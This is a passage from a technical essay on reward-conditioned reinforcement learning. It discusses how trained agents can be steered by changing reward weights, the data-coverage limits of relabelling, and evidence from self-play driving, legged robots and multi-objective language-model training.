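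The correlations are also uncertain. If the 48 pairs were independent, the 95 per cent confidence intervals would be about 0.26 to 0.69 for the correlation of 0.51, and about −0.62 to −0.14 for the correlation of −0.41. The pairs aren't independent, because they reuse the same eight tasks and seven rewards, so the true intervals are probably wider. Even if the correlation is exactly 0.51, it accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the contributions.

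Testing whether gradient conflict causes the gain would require changing the amount of conflict while keeping the rewards fixed. Gradient surgery (Yu et al., 2020) could do this by removing the part of each gradient that opposes another. If the gain remained with the conflict removed from the start, conflict could not be its source.

### A driving study in which conditioning hurt

Conditioning on reward weights doesn't always help with the main task. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) trains simulated cars by self-play, in which one network drives every car in the scene. One of its comparison agents takes as input the reward weights for reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. The paper tests the agents on 10,000 traffic scenes held out from training, and the main score is the percentage of cars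 that reach their goal without a collision.

| Agent | Score | Collisions | Off road | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conditioning | 99.29% | 1.92% | 0.87% | 0.24% |
| Conditioned on reward weights | 94.70% | 4.60% | 4.30% | 1.81% |
| Conditioned on a role | 99.41% | 2.25% | 1.13% | 0.20% |

The score and the collision rate can't be shares of the same total, since they add up to more than 100 for the unconditioned agent. Still, the agent with reward weights did worse on every measure, and the gap of 4.59 points is far larger than the variation between the four seeds. It also did worse on two other sets of driving scenes it had never trained on, scoring 91.82 per cent on nuPlan against the unconditioned agent's 97.97, and 69.44 against 78.03 per cent on Argoverse 2.

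Marvi and colleagues call this loss a "diversity tax". They argue that variable weights force one policy to represent incompatible objectives, which makes it a worse driver. Their own method keeps the task weights fixed and conditions each car on a role. Half the cars drive normally, and the other half earn an extra reward for making nearby cars less certain what to do. The role-conditioned agent slightly outscored the unconditioned one, so adding a conditioning input doesn't have to reduce performance.

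The way the weights enter the network probably isn't the cause either. The agent with reward weights received them through simple concatenation, as additional numbers alongside its other inputs. When Marvi and colleagues used concatenation for the role signal, the score was 99.35 per cent, only 0.06 points below their preferred design.

Marvi and colleagues trained their agent differently from RCRL, which could explain much of the gap. They used PPO, an on-policy algorithm, and did not relabel steps for other weightings. Steps driven with a low collision weight therefore train the agent for that weight only, and the agent has to divide its 1.5 billion training steps among all the weightings. An RCRL agent takes every step under the nominal reward and relabels the same steps to learn about the alternatives. At the default setting, half its training examples use the nominal reward.

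Self-play adds a complication that doesn't arise with a single robot dog. The other cars run on the same network, so a change in its weights also changes the traffic. A car that learns alongside cars with a very small collision penalty is training in traffic that may differ from the traffic in the test.

The driving result is therefore weak evidence about RCRL, but it agrees with the multi-objective agent's poor results on the dog tasks. In both cases, agents that divided their practice among many objectives did worse on the main one. Neither comparison separates the effect of less practice on the main objective from the effect of fitting several objectives into one network.

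The scale of training may also matter. The conditioned baseline is a small imitation of GigaFlow, a self-play driving system that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues presented in 2025. Training runs in the study by Marvi and colleagues took about nine hours on a single graphics processor. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports that GigaFlow trained for ten days on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, and calls its reward conditioning highly effective at producing robust drivers. It also warns that designers who adopt the approach end up searching for a good range of weights instead of a good reward, so a poorly chosen range could also explain a weak result.

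Other attempts to follow GigaFlow have also fallen short of it. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes reward-conditioned policies that were trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and did worse than GigaFlow on two driving benchmarks. The likely causes included cars exploiting the reward at traffic-light stop lines, ignoring stop signs and relying too much on other cars to give way, so reward conditioning may not be the reason a reproduction falls short.

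None of these driving projects tests RCRL, and as of October 2026 no independent group appears to have published a replication. All the evidence that RCRL improves the nominal task comes from the people who proposed it, although SimbaV2 and DrQv2 are other groups' algorithms and the SimbaV2 comparison used the official code. A replication could begin with the 34 SimbaV2 tasks that Nauman and colleagues left out, including all of MyoSuite, where the agent controls simulated muscles.

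## Steering a trained agent, and what its experience cannot teach

An operator who wants a trained agent to behave differently can change ψ without changing the network. Whether the agent then behaves as intended depends largely on its stored experience, because an RCRL agent collects experience only under the nominal reward.

### Two ways to measure steerability

Steerability is how well an agent's behaviour follows a change in the reward specification after training. One way to measure it is to compare a physical quantity, such as running speed, with the value the operator asked for. Another is to compare the return the agent earns under the requested reward with the best return that any policy could earn under it:

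shortfall(ψ) = J_ψ(best policy for ψ) − J_ψ(agent given ψ)

Here J_ψ is the expected return when ψ defines the reward.

The two measures can conflict. Suppose the operator of the delivery robot raises λ from 0.5 to 1.5, and the robot responds by taking the Fast route at a crawl, which gives totals of 5 for progress and 4 for disturbance. Disturbance has fallen by a third, so the behaviour has moved in the requested direction. But the return under the new reward is 5 − 1.5 × 4 = −1, compared with 1 if the robot had not changed its behaviour and 4.5 if it had taken Slow.

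A high return doesn't prove that an agent is steerable either. Slow is the best route at both λ = 0.9 and λ = 1.5, so a robot trained only at 0.9, with no input for λ, would still earn the full 4.5 after a change to 1.5. A test of steering therefore needs a baseline, which is the return of an agent that can't respond to the request.

### Three tests of changed requests

Nauman and colleagues recorded both measures for three simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite, with SimbaV2 as the backbone. After a million training steps, they changed the ψ input without updating the network and averaged ten episodes for each request. They repeated the whole procedure with ten seeds.

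| Body | Nominal task | What the request sets | Values tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | Run fast | Target speed | 0 to 12, in steps of 1 |
| Hopper | Hop, standing above a height of about 0.6 | Target standing height | 0.30 to 0.70, in steps of 0.05 |
| Humanoid | Walk | Multiplier on the control cost | 0.0625 to 16, doubling each time |

The humanoid's reward is a product, so the multiplier is applied to an exponent. If a step's control score is 0.9, an exponent of 0.0625 turns it into 0.99 and an exponent of 16 turns it into 0.19. The same effort therefore hardly affects the reward at the low end but removes about four-fifths of it at the high end.

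On the alternative objectives, RCRL scored 0.58 on average, and an agent trained only on the nominal reward scored 0.26. The single-task agent behaves the same way whatever objective is requested, so its score comes entirely from overlap between that behaviour and the alternative rewards. The gain of 0.32 is therefore a better measure of what conditioning added than RCRL's score of 0.58. RCRL's scores fell as the requested objectives moved further from the nominal task.

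Some requests were out of reach, so a score of 0.58 doesn't mean the agent achieved 58 per cent of what was possible. The top speed recorded in single-task training was about 11, so an agent asked for 12 would probably have fallen short however well it had learned to follow requests. Measuring the shortfall properly would require a specialist agent for each of the 31 requests.

For comparison, Nauman and colleagues trained an agent that also acted under the alternative rewards. It used 3 million interactions to RCRL's 1 million, and they describe the results as comparable. This is good evidence that relabelling can replace practice under those rewards for requests of this kind. It is weaker evidence about how much practice would have added, because the agents may have differed in more than exploration. In the March version of the paper, the comparison agent was BRC, whose critic is eight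 times as wide as SimbaV2's.

These requests also suit the method because the agent still had data on slow running at the end of training, even though its nominal reward had always favoured running fast. A cheetah that learns to run at 11 has to pass through every lower speed, and it makes many slow, clumsy attempts early in training. The replay buffer holds a million steps, so the agent never discarded those attempts.

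Switching to a different task is harder. Nauman and colleagues also switched a simulated humanoid between HumanoidBench tasks, and it reached at most 40 per cent of optimal performance without further training. Missing experience may not explain the whole gap, since the robot can't sense the obstacles in some of those tasks.

### Rewards outside the training list

In all three steering tests, Nauman and colleagues requested rewards that they had also used for relabelling during training, so "zero-shot" here means only that the agent had no further training. These tests can't show whether an agent that runs well at the trained speeds of 5 and 6 would also run well at 5.5.

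With SimbaV2 and BRC, the operator couldn't make such a request directly. RCRL gives these backbones a fixed list of alternative rewards, with 1,024 entries when it generates them by rescaling the nominal reward. During training, the network learns an embedding, a vector of numbers, for each entry, and the agent receives that embedding as its description of the reward. The list is finite because both backbones rescale rewards to a standard range, and RCRL keeps separate running statistics for each reward.

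A reward outside the list has no row. The operator could use the row for the closest listed reward, or average the rows for speeds 5 and 6. But the numbers in a row have no fixed meaning, so the average might not produce a speed of 5.5.

A list of 1,024 covers the possible weights more coarsely as the number of reward components grows. Spread evenly, it would allow about ten values for each of three weights, but only between two and three for each of Lunar Lander's eight.

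The range of the alternatives matters as well as their number. The sampling code in Nauman and colleagues' March version draws the scaling factors for each alternative either all between 0.25 and 1 or all between 1 and 4, so it never changes the ratio between two weights by more than a factor of four. Raising the delivery robot's λ from 0.5 to 1.5 is a threefold change, so it would fall within the range. If the people in the building wanted λ = 2.5, a fivefold change, the list would have no entry for it.

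The DrQv2 version takes the scaling factors themselves as additional inputs instead of using a table, so it can accept combinations that never occurred in training. But the image-based tests with DrQv2 measured only the nominal reward, so they don't show how well the agent follows a new combination.

### Values for actions the agent never tried

A reward can be on the list and still be one that the agent has little chance of learning. With ψ as an input, the rule for updating the critic becomes

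Q(s, a, ψ) ← r_ψ(s, a) + γQ(s′, a′, ψ)

Relabelling gives the correct reward r_ψ for the stored step. The last term is less reliable because it requires the value of a′, the action the actor would choose in the next state under ψ, and the agent may never have taken that action there.

The network produces a number anyway, by extrapolating from the steps it was trained on. Some of these estimates will be too high and others too low. The actor is trained to pick actions with high estimates, so it tends to pick actions whose estimates are too high. The update then carries the error back to earlier steps, so actions that lead to the overrated action become overrated too.

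Under the nominal reward, the agent corrects such mistakes by acting on them. Suppose the critic overestimates the value of a shortcut through the loading bay at λ = 0.5. The robot tries the shortcut, gets stuck behind a lorry, and stores the result. Later updates then lower the estimate. If the critic makes the same mistake only at λ = 1.5, the robot never tries the shortcut, and the mistake can persist until an operator changes the setting.

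Nauman and colleagues acknowledge this limit: an RCRL agent may need more exploration to learn behaviour that is rare under the nominal policy. How rare it is depends heavily on the number of unusual actions it takes in a row. Suppose that the only quiet route in the building requires ten successive turns, each of which the robot makes with a probability of 5 per cent. Even if every one of a million stored steps were a chance to begin the route, the data would be expected to contain:

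| Unusual actions in a row | Expected occurrences in a million attempts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 |
| 2 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 125 |
| 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0.0000001 |

The chance of completing all ten turns is 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10¹³. The critic can stitch together parts of different runs, but it needs data from each part, and in this example the data end at about the fifth turn. Unless the robot's other trips take it to the later corridors, the critic has to extrapolate the value of half the route.

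A small change of speed is different. Suppose the robot usually drives at 1 metre per second, but its speed varies between 0.8 and 1.2. The data then contain slow steps in every corridor, and each one leaves the robot somewhere it often goes. The critic can combine slow steps from different trips to estimate the value of a whole trip at 0.8 metres per second, even though the robot never made such a trip.

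### When one agent learns from another's actions

*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) tests how much an agent loses when it can't act on its own estimates. Its design follows a 1963 experiment in which Held and Hein coupled two young animals so that both received the same visual input but only one controlled their movement. Only the animal in control developed adequate vision.

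In the "tandem" version, two agents with the same architecture learn from identical batches of data in the same order, but their networks start with different random weights. The active agent plays the game and generates the data, while the passive agent plays only when the researchers evaluate it. The passive agent did much worse on most of the Atari games that Ostrovski and colleagues tested, although the same data had been enough for the active agent.

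The active and passive networks usually agreed about the actions that the active agent took, which were common in the data, but agreed less about the alternatives. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75 per cent of states, on average across 57 games. In about 12 games, the passive network also greatly overestimated some values, and the errors grew during training.

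Errors passed back through the update rule were not the main cause of the performance gap between the passive and active agents. When Ostrovski and colleagues gave the passive agent the active agent's target values, the overestimation disappeared but most of the gap remained. More training on the same data made the passive agent worse. In another experiment, they copied a trained agent, let the original keep playing without further learning, and trained the copy on data from the original's play. The copy quickly lost the original's ability in all but the easiest games.

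For an alternative reward, RCRL is much like the passive agent, since it learns from actions chosen for another purpose. It is worse off in one respect, because the two tandem agents had the same reward and so the data concentrated on states that mattered for both. For example, a robot that drives through busy corridors to save time collects little data on the back route.

RCRL has an advantage over the passive agent, because its alternative rewards share a network with a reward the agent acts on. Ostrovski and colleagues found that the performance gap between the passive and active agents shrank as the two shared more layers. A passive agent that trained only its own output layer performed about as well as the active one. Sharing a network may similarly help explain why RCRL could be steered at all. The comparison isn't exact, because RCRL's network takes ψ as input alongside the state and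 can process different rewards differently.

*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tandem comparison with DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns to predict the effects of its actions and trains its actor on experience simulated from those predictions. Across 31 tasks, with three seeds each, agents that learned without acting generally did worse than the agents that had gathered the data. This happened even though the approach might be expected to cope better, since an action moves a robot the same way whatever the reward.

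In a simple maze, only the active agent reached the goal. Chen and colleagues counted how often the training data included each place along an agent's final path. The median was 650 visits for the active agent, 37 for a tandem agent, and 54.5 for an agent that had the whole data set from the start. The offline agents drifted into places where their predictions were poor, which led to actions that took them further off course. Some of the shortfall remained even when an offline agent used the active agent's prediction model, so accurate predictions along the active agent's path were not enough.

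Chen and colleagues got worse results when they trained on only the later, more successful half of an active agent's experience than when they used all of it. This matters when choosing a buffer size in RCRL, because an agent with a buffer of a million steps loses its early experience if training continues for 3 million. The remaining steps would mostly show the agent pursuing the nominal reward competently, without the cheetah's slow first attempts. A longer run could therefore improve performance on the nominal task but make the agent harder to steer, unless the designer enlarges the buffer or keeps a sample of old steps.

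### When relabelled data make a task worse

Relabelling can also hurt. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Data Sharing for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used recorded data to train a simulated two-legged walker to run forward, run backward and jump. They compared training each task on only its own data with relabelling all the data for all three tasks. Relabelling improved five of nine results. When the data for every task was mediocre, it raised the average return from 285 to 748.

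Adding data from other tasks hurt performance most on a task that already had good data. An agent trained on 5,000 steps of expert jumping scored 1,575. When Yu and colleagues added more than 25 times as much data from the two running tasks, labeled with the correct rewards for jumping, the score fell to 885.

The likely reason is that the offline algorithm used here penalizes a policy for departing from the actions in its data. When most of the data show running, the penalty pulls the agent towards running and away from a good jump. Yu and colleagues found that relabelling increased the divergence between the jumping policy and the average behaviour in its data from 3 to 27.5.

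RCRL's backbones don't have this penalty, so they won't necessarily have the same fault. Adding it would make the critic's extrapolation safer but also keep every alternative policy close to the nominal behaviour. At λ = 1.5, for example, it would penalize the delivery robot for avoiding the busy corridors that appear throughout its data.

As a remedy, Yu and colleagues proposed sharing data selectively. Their method relabels a step for another task only if a deliberately cautious estimate of its value exceeds the average estimate for that task's own data. It beat the next best method on each group of tasks by 17.5 per cent on average. The method would need adapting for RCRL, whose alternative rewards have no data of their own for the comparison.

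All these methods also need a formula for the other reward. *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that if people assign rewards by hand, they also have to label every borrowed step. RCRL avoids that work by storing the reward components.

### Data good enough for any reward

A designer could avoid the coverage problem by gathering data that would serve any reward. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) worked out how much data this would take. The agent first explores without a reward. It then receives any number of reward functions and has to find a nearly optimal policy for each from the data it already has.

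The number of episodes required depends on the number of states S, the number of actions A, the number of steps per episode H, and the permitted loss ε. Leaving out logarithmic factors, Jin and colleagues compare:

- one known reward: SAH²/ε²
- any reward, at minimum: S²AH²/ε²

Covering every possible reward therefore takes at least S times as much data as learning one. If the delivery robot's building has 1,000 distinguishable positions, the robot needs at least 1,000 times as many trips.

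Jin and colleagues' algorithm takes one state at a time and temporarily rewards the agent for reaching it. Once the agent has learned routes to all the reachable states, it gathers data by following these routes in random order and acting at random when it arrives. The algorithm can ignore states that no policy reaches with more than a tiny probability, since they can't affect the return much.

Their guarantee also gives coverage an exact meaning. For every state that matters, every action in it and every policy π,

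P_π(s, a) / μ(s, a) ≤ 2SAH

The numerator is the probability that policy π takes action a in state s at a given step, and μ(s, a) is the probability of the same event in the data. With 1,000 positions, four actions and 100 steps, the limit is 800,000. An action that some policy is certain to take must therefore occur, on average, at least once every 800,000 episodes. In the example with ten unusual turns, the ratio for the last turn is about 10¹³.

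These guarantees assume a finite number of states that the agent can tell apart, which a robot with continuous joint angles doesn't have. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) extends the approach to environments described by a limited set of features, with the agent rewarding itself for reducing its uncertainty. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) reports a data requirement of order d³H⁶/ε² for a linear method, where d is the number of features and H is the number of steps in an episode. With 100 steps, H⁶ alone is 10¹². These figures are worst-case upper bounds, but they give no reason to expect universal coverage to require little data.

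The guarantee covers every reward anyone could write, including one chosen to exploit gaps in the data. Someone who wants a steerable robot usually needs much less. The cheetah tests, for example, involved 13 target speeds. By the same formulas, learning 13 known rewards separately would take 13 times as much data as learning one, and relabelling should reduce that amount where the best behaviours overlap.

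### How much to explore beyond the nominal task

The obvious remedy for missing experience is to let the agent act under some of the alternative rewards during training. The ten-task comparison with the multi-objective agent, which explored in this way, gives a rough idea of when this is worthwhile. If an operator uses the alternatives for a share p of the time, RCRL and the multi-objective agent earn the same average score on Walker when

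828(1 − p) + 633p = 807(1 − p) + 797p

or p ≈ 0.11. Broader exploration is the better choice if the operator changes the reward for more than about 11 per cent of the robot's work. On Humanoid, the threshold is about 73 per cent. On Dog, broader exploration lowered both scores, so no share justifies it at that training budget. These are learning-curve scores, and the thresholds could be lower for agents that trained for longer.

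A designer can give the agent some practice under the alternatives without giving each an equal share. Ostrovski and colleagues found that most of the damage disappeared when 10 to 20 per cent of the passive agent's data came from its own play, and all of it disappeared when half did. Chen and colleagues generally restored their offline agents' performance with about 10 per cent. In both studies, though, the extra data served a single reward. If an RCRL agent spent a tenth of its million steps on alternatives, it would have about 7,700 steps for each of the cheetah's 13 speeds, or about 100 for each entry in a list of 1,024.

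When the list is long, it makes more sense to practise only where data are scarce. Chen and colleagues tried a version of this for single tasks, comparing the agent's prediction errors on fresh runs with its errors on stored data and letting it gather more experience when the ratio exceeded 1.35. The agents needed only 5.67 per cent additional data on average. This figure excludes the test runs, which took four episodes every 5,000 steps, or 800 episodes in a million-step run. If each episode lasted 1,000 steps, the tests would use far more interaction than the practice they triggered. For RCRL, a designer could test each request much less often, perhaps only near the end of training.

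Exploring only for novelty reaches more states but wastes effort on hard problems. When Chen and colleagues trained agents only on data from such exploration, the agents did much worse than usual at making a four-legged robot run and at picking up and placing an object. Weighting the task and novelty equally in the reward improved results on the four-legged robot, especially for the offline agents. The best mixture varied between tasks, so the designer would have to choose one more weight.

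Exploration on a physical robot has drawbacks that these scores don't measure, and they depend on which rewards the robot explores. A delivery robot that makes some of its training trips at λ = 1.5 loses a little time and learns the back route. At λ = 0.125, the lowest value in RCRL's default range, it would practise rushing through crowded corridors. The designer could let the robot act only under the cautious settings and learn about the reckless ones by relabelling. The robot would then be easier to steer towards quiet than towards speed.

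## Vehicles, robots and language models trained under many reward weightings

When simulation takes little compute, a designer can train the agent under every reward weighting instead of relying on experience gathered under one nominal reward to cover them all. The driving and robot systems described here draw new reward weights for each episode and give them to the agent, which acts on them. None has a nominal reward in RCRL's sense, because no single weighting governs how the agent gathers experience. They all train with PPO or a variant of it, so the agent learns from each step only about the weighting used for that step.

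These systems are therefore good evidence about whether people can steer a trained machine with reward weights, but very poor evidence about whether an agent can learn other behaviours from nominal experience alone. The largest driving system also used more than a trillion steps of training, compared with a million per agent in the RCRL steering tests.

### One policy for all the traffic

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes GigaFlow, which Marvi and colleagues imitated on a small scale. A single network with six million parameters controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian in the simulation. Its inputs are the nearby map, the agent's own state, the positions and speeds of nearby agents, and a conditioning vector C. C contains the agent's reward weights and a description of how its vehicle handles.

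The reward has terms for reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and keeping to the centre and direction of the lane, with penalties for running red lights or stop signs and for exceeding limits on acceleration and jerk. The simulator draws the weights separately for each agent. The University of Tartu's attempt to build a similar system gives a sense of how much the drivers can differ. In the reward that *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* sets out, reaching a waypoint always earns 0.25, and hitting another vehicle at v metres per second costs

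C_collision × (1 + 0.1v)

where C_collision is a random number between 0 and 1. At 10 metres per second, a driver with a weight of 1 loses 2 points in a crash, as much as it earns from eight waypoints. A driver with a weight of 0.1 loses 0.2, which is less than it earns from one.

Each GigaFlow agent sees its own reward weights but not its neighbours'. Some neighbours are cautious, others are likely to run a red light, and a few will drive against the traffic. A careful car can't rely on the others to stop, so it has to learn to cope with all of them. Training among such varied drivers is useful even if nobody changes the weights afterwards. A robot dog that learns alone doesn't get this benefit.

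*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* gives some support to this explanation. It reports on driving policies trained by self-play under two fixed rewards, one with three kinds of term and one that also covered comfort and lane position. After up to 100 billion training steps, the policies' at-fault collision rates still differed depending on whether they drove among copies of themselves or among cars that followed a simple rule-based model. The difference was larger under the more detailed reward. The paper describes GigaFlow's varied drivers as an effective remedy.

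GigaFlow ran 38,400 simulated worlds at once on eight graphics processors, with up to 150 vehicles in each. A full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving. At the reported cost of under $5 per million kilometres, the run would cost less than $8,000.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested one policy, without further training, on three outside benchmarks. CARLA uses simulated routes of one to three kilometres with staged hazards, while nuPlan and Waymax use scenes of 8 to 14 seconds taken from recorded traffic. The policy beat the best specialist system on each, although it was trained without human driving data. In Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and the researchers judged only five of them both avoidable and the policy's fault. In long simulations it averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, but this is weaker evidence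 about performance on real roads because the same network controlled all the other vehicles.

Benchmark scores measure how well a policy drives, but not how closely it follows a change in C or how much the random weights contributed beyond the amount of training. The amount of training may matter a great deal, since the small imitation of GigaFlow that drove worse with reward weights had 1.5 billion training steps, and GigaFlow had more than 600 times as many.

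The Tartu policies also fell far short of the original, scoring between 17 and 30 on three sets of CARLA routes where GigaFlow scored between 92 and 99. Less training doesn't fully explain the gap, because a Tartu policy trained on 630 years of driving scored about the same as another, with a different architecture, trained on only 57. The second policy's record of collisions with vehicles and pedestrians was broadly similar to GigaFlow's, but it lost many points at traffic lights and stop signs, where the reward didn't match the benchmark's rules.

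The Tartu researchers nevertheless confirmed that changing the weights produced the intended variety of driving styles. So a policy can follow its weights and still drive badly by a standard that the reward leaves out. The researchers deliberately included no penalty for passing a stop sign, because their map didn't distinguish stop signs from the far more common yield signs. As a result, an operator can't make the car stop at stop signs by raising a weight.

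### The same idea with cameras

GigaFlow receives the exact positions of nearby vehicles, which a real car has to work out from its sensors. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a policy that plans from camera images. Its simulator, Gigapixel, draws vehicles as plain boxes and roads as flat strips, which is much faster than producing realistic pictures. *Pictura* (2026), another simulator of this kind, also gives each agent its reward weights as an input.

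Reinforcement learning directly from images would have required too much practice, so Rowe and colleagues split the training into three stages:

1. A small teacher network learns by self-play from exact positions, with twelve reward coefficients drawn afresh for each vehicle.
2. A larger student network learns to plan from the drawn images. It gradually takes over the driving of every vehicle, and the teacher supplies the path it would have taken from wherever the student has ended up. Both receive the same coefficients, so the student learns a cautious plan for a cautious setting and a bold plan for a bold one.
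3. The researchers adapt the student's vision to real photographs by pairing each photograph with a drawing of the same scene. The part of the network that plans the route stays fixed.

In a test with a smaller network, the second stage needed about 3,000 times fewer steps than reinforcement learning from images to reach the same driving score.

The finished system scored 38.5 on HUGSIM, a benchmark built from real street scenes, while the same architecture trained to imitate human drivers scored 35.7. With a simpler version of the architecture, the scores were 33.2 and 20.7, respectively. On a second benchmark, NAVSIM-v2, the finished system scored 50.1 and its imitation-trained counterpart 48.3, but a version with additional simulated recovery data scored 54.7.

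All these tests used one "careful-driver" setting. It sets the weights for collisions, leaving the road, comfort, lane alignment and red lights to the maximum of their training ranges. Surprisingly, it sets the weight for speeding to zero.

The careful setting appears to have lowered the self-play system's score on HUGSIM's hardest scenes, where other vehicles behave aggressively. It scored 21.6, compared with 32.5 for the human-trained system. Rowe and colleagues reviewed the recordings and found that their self-play car tended to give way and get stuck, while the human-trained car, which drove faster, often got clear of the aggressive vehicles. The human-trained car also hit things harder, at an average of 5.27 metres per second compared with 1.95.

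This would have been a natural place to test steering. The policy had learned bolder styles, so a higher weight on progress might have freed the car without retraining, or it might have brought back the hard collisions. Rowe and colleagues report results only for the careful setting, so their benchmarks don't show which would have happened.

### Tuning a walking robot by hand

Alegre, Serifi and colleagues (2025) tested steering more directly, on physical robots. In *AMOR*, they trained a controller that makes a two-legged robot copy recorded human movements such as walking and dancing. The recordings don't fit the robot exactly, and some contain poses in which it would lose its balance, so the controller has to copy some parts of a movement more closely than others.

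AMOR divides this decision among seven objectives. Four concern the positions of the upper body, the lower body, the ankles, and the hands and feet, and a fifth concerns the orientation of the trunk. The sixth is velocity, and the seventh is smoothness, which penalizes large forces and abrupt changes of action. The seven weights are never negative and add up to 1. For each training episode, the simulator draws a combination of weights uniformly at random from the whole range, which stays fixed until the episode ends.

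The critic predicts a separate return for each objective. From these predictions the algorithm calculates an action's advantage on each objective, Aᵢ, and combines the seven:

A_w = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + w₇A₇

The policy becomes more likely to take actions with a high A_w. As with successor features, separate predictions work because the reward is a weighted sum.

Training took about five days on one graphics processor. Alegre and colleagues then moved the controller to a robot with 20 joints and changed the reward weights while it ran. During a dance, the physical robot shook much more than the simulated one. Raising the weight on smoothness reduced the shaking and brought the robot's movements closer to the simulation.

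The harder test was a double pirouette, which an earlier controller with fixed weights couldn't perform. AMOR couldn't do it with a single setting either, because the robot needed a high weight on velocity at the start, to build up enough spin, and a high weight on smoothness at the end. Finding the right sequence took about a day of experiments on the robot. If each change of weights had required retraining, every attempt would have taken another five days.

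For someone with a misspecified reward, the dance is the most encouraging result in this group of studies. Equal weights were acceptable in simulation, but the real robot shook. The designers could fix this because they could see the shaking, smoothness was one of the seven objectives, and they could change its weight without retraining. Without a smoothness objective, they would have had no direct way to penalize the shaking.

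The hardware evidence is also thin. The system's developers tuned two movements on one robot and reported recordings of the joints rather than success rates over repeated trials. The simulated tests were more systematic. Alegre and colleagues ran 32,768 episodes at each of three smoothness weights and found that the smoothness score shifted as requested. They also trained a second policy that picks the weights automatically.

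### Three preferences for a four-legged robot

Seven weights are a lot for an operator to manage, and some of them describe engineering details instead of anything the operator wants. Mousa, Rachman and colleagues (2026), in *PROMO*, gave a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, just three preferences. Tracking means following speed and turning commands. Stability means keeping the body level and steady, and efficiency means using little force and changing actions gradually. The reward is

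r = w_T × tracking + w_S × stability + w_E × efficiency + fixed terms

where the three weights add up to 1. The fixed terms encourage proper steps, even use of all four feet and a normal posture. They always have the same weight, whatever the operator asks for.

Mousa and colleagues also tested the simulated robot without this division. It fell in 6.0 per cent of runs with the fixed terms in place, 13.1 per cent when they removed the terms, and 16.5 per cent when they merged them into the three preferences. When they made the terms a fourth preference, it fell in 21.8 per cent of runs and followed changes in the weights less reliably. However, an operator can't correct a mistake in the terms while they are fixed. If the chosen posture is wrong for a robot carrying a load, none of the three preferences addresses it.

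The researchers ran the trained policy on the physical robot without further training and compared four settings. The balanced setting gives each preference a third of the weight, and each of the other three gives one preference a weight of 0.8 and the remaining two 0.1 each. In the most controlled comparison, the robot received the same recorded commands under every setting. The figures are averages of five trials.

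| Setting | Position error (m) | Energy (joules per metre) | Peak tilt (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.534 | 124.6 | 0.196 |
| Tracking | 0.405 | 169.6 | 0.281 |
| Stability | 0.538 | 132.4 | 0.158 |
| Efficiency | 0.624 | 102.3 | 0.187 |

Each setting did best on the measure it was meant to improve, reducing position error by 24 per cent, energy use by 18 per cent or peak tilt by 19 per cent compared with the balanced setting. But the tracking setting also increased energy use by 36 per cent and tilted the body 43 per cent further.

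Mousa and colleagues lead with larger improvements of 38.7 per cent for position error, 30.4 per cent for energy and 59.0 per cent for tilt. These come from other runs, in which a person drove the robot with a joystick, so the commands could have varied along with the preferences. The smaller figures from the recorded commands are the better estimate of the weights' effect.

In the joystick runs, the stability setting unexpectedly gave a smaller position error than the tracking setting when the robot moved fast, 0.919 metres compared with 1.187. At low speed, the stability setting kept the robot steady but followed commands surprisingly poorly, missing the commanded velocity by 2.203 metres per second, compared with 0.332 for the balanced setting. Mousa and colleagues don't claim statistical significance with five trials per condition, and the hardware tests covered only these four settings.

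### Scores and weights in language models

Developers of language models also have to balance competing qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. They often train a separate reward model, a network that scores answers, for each quality. Two methods from 2024 give users different ways to adjust the balance after training.

*Rewards-in-Context*, by Rui Yang and colleagues, starts with a fixed set of questions and answers. Every reward model scores every answer, and the method writes the scores into the prompt. The language model learns, by ordinary supervised training, to produce each answer from the question and its scores. A user who wants a very helpful and fairly harmless answer puts matching target scores in the prompt. If the user gives weights instead, the method first converts them to target scores. A further stage of training adds new answers that the model wrote for ambitious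 targets. The method reportedly used about a tenth of the computing time that reinforcement learning with several rewards required.

In robotics terms, this is return conditioning with one target for each objective, so a user can ask for a combination of scores that the data don't contain. For example, the data may have no answer to a difficult question that earns top scores for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

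*Rewards-in-Context* also comes closer than the driving and robot systems to learning from nominal experience. Its first stage uses stored answers written without the target scores in mind, and rescores them. But the method scores a complete answer at once, so it doesn't have to estimate what would follow an untried action. Its success with stored answers therefore doesn't show that relabelling will work for a robot.

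Wang, Kidambi and colleagues took the other approach in *Conditional Language Policy*, which conditions on weights during reinforcement learning. The algorithm draws a set of weights, the model writes answers under them, and the weighted sum of the reward models' scores determines which answers become more likely. In the fullest version, the model keeps a separate set of parameters for each objective and mixes them in proportion to the weights. With two objectives,

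θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂

An earlier method trained θ₁ and θ₂ separately and mixed them only at the end, without training the mixtures. Wang and colleagues trained the mixtures too and obtained better trade-offs on two summarization tasks. Like GigaFlow, which drives under each weighting, their model writes new text under each one, so their study doesn't test learning from a single nominal reward. Both language studies also used reward models to judge the results, so a high score shows only that the text met the reward model's criteria, which may themselves be misspecified.

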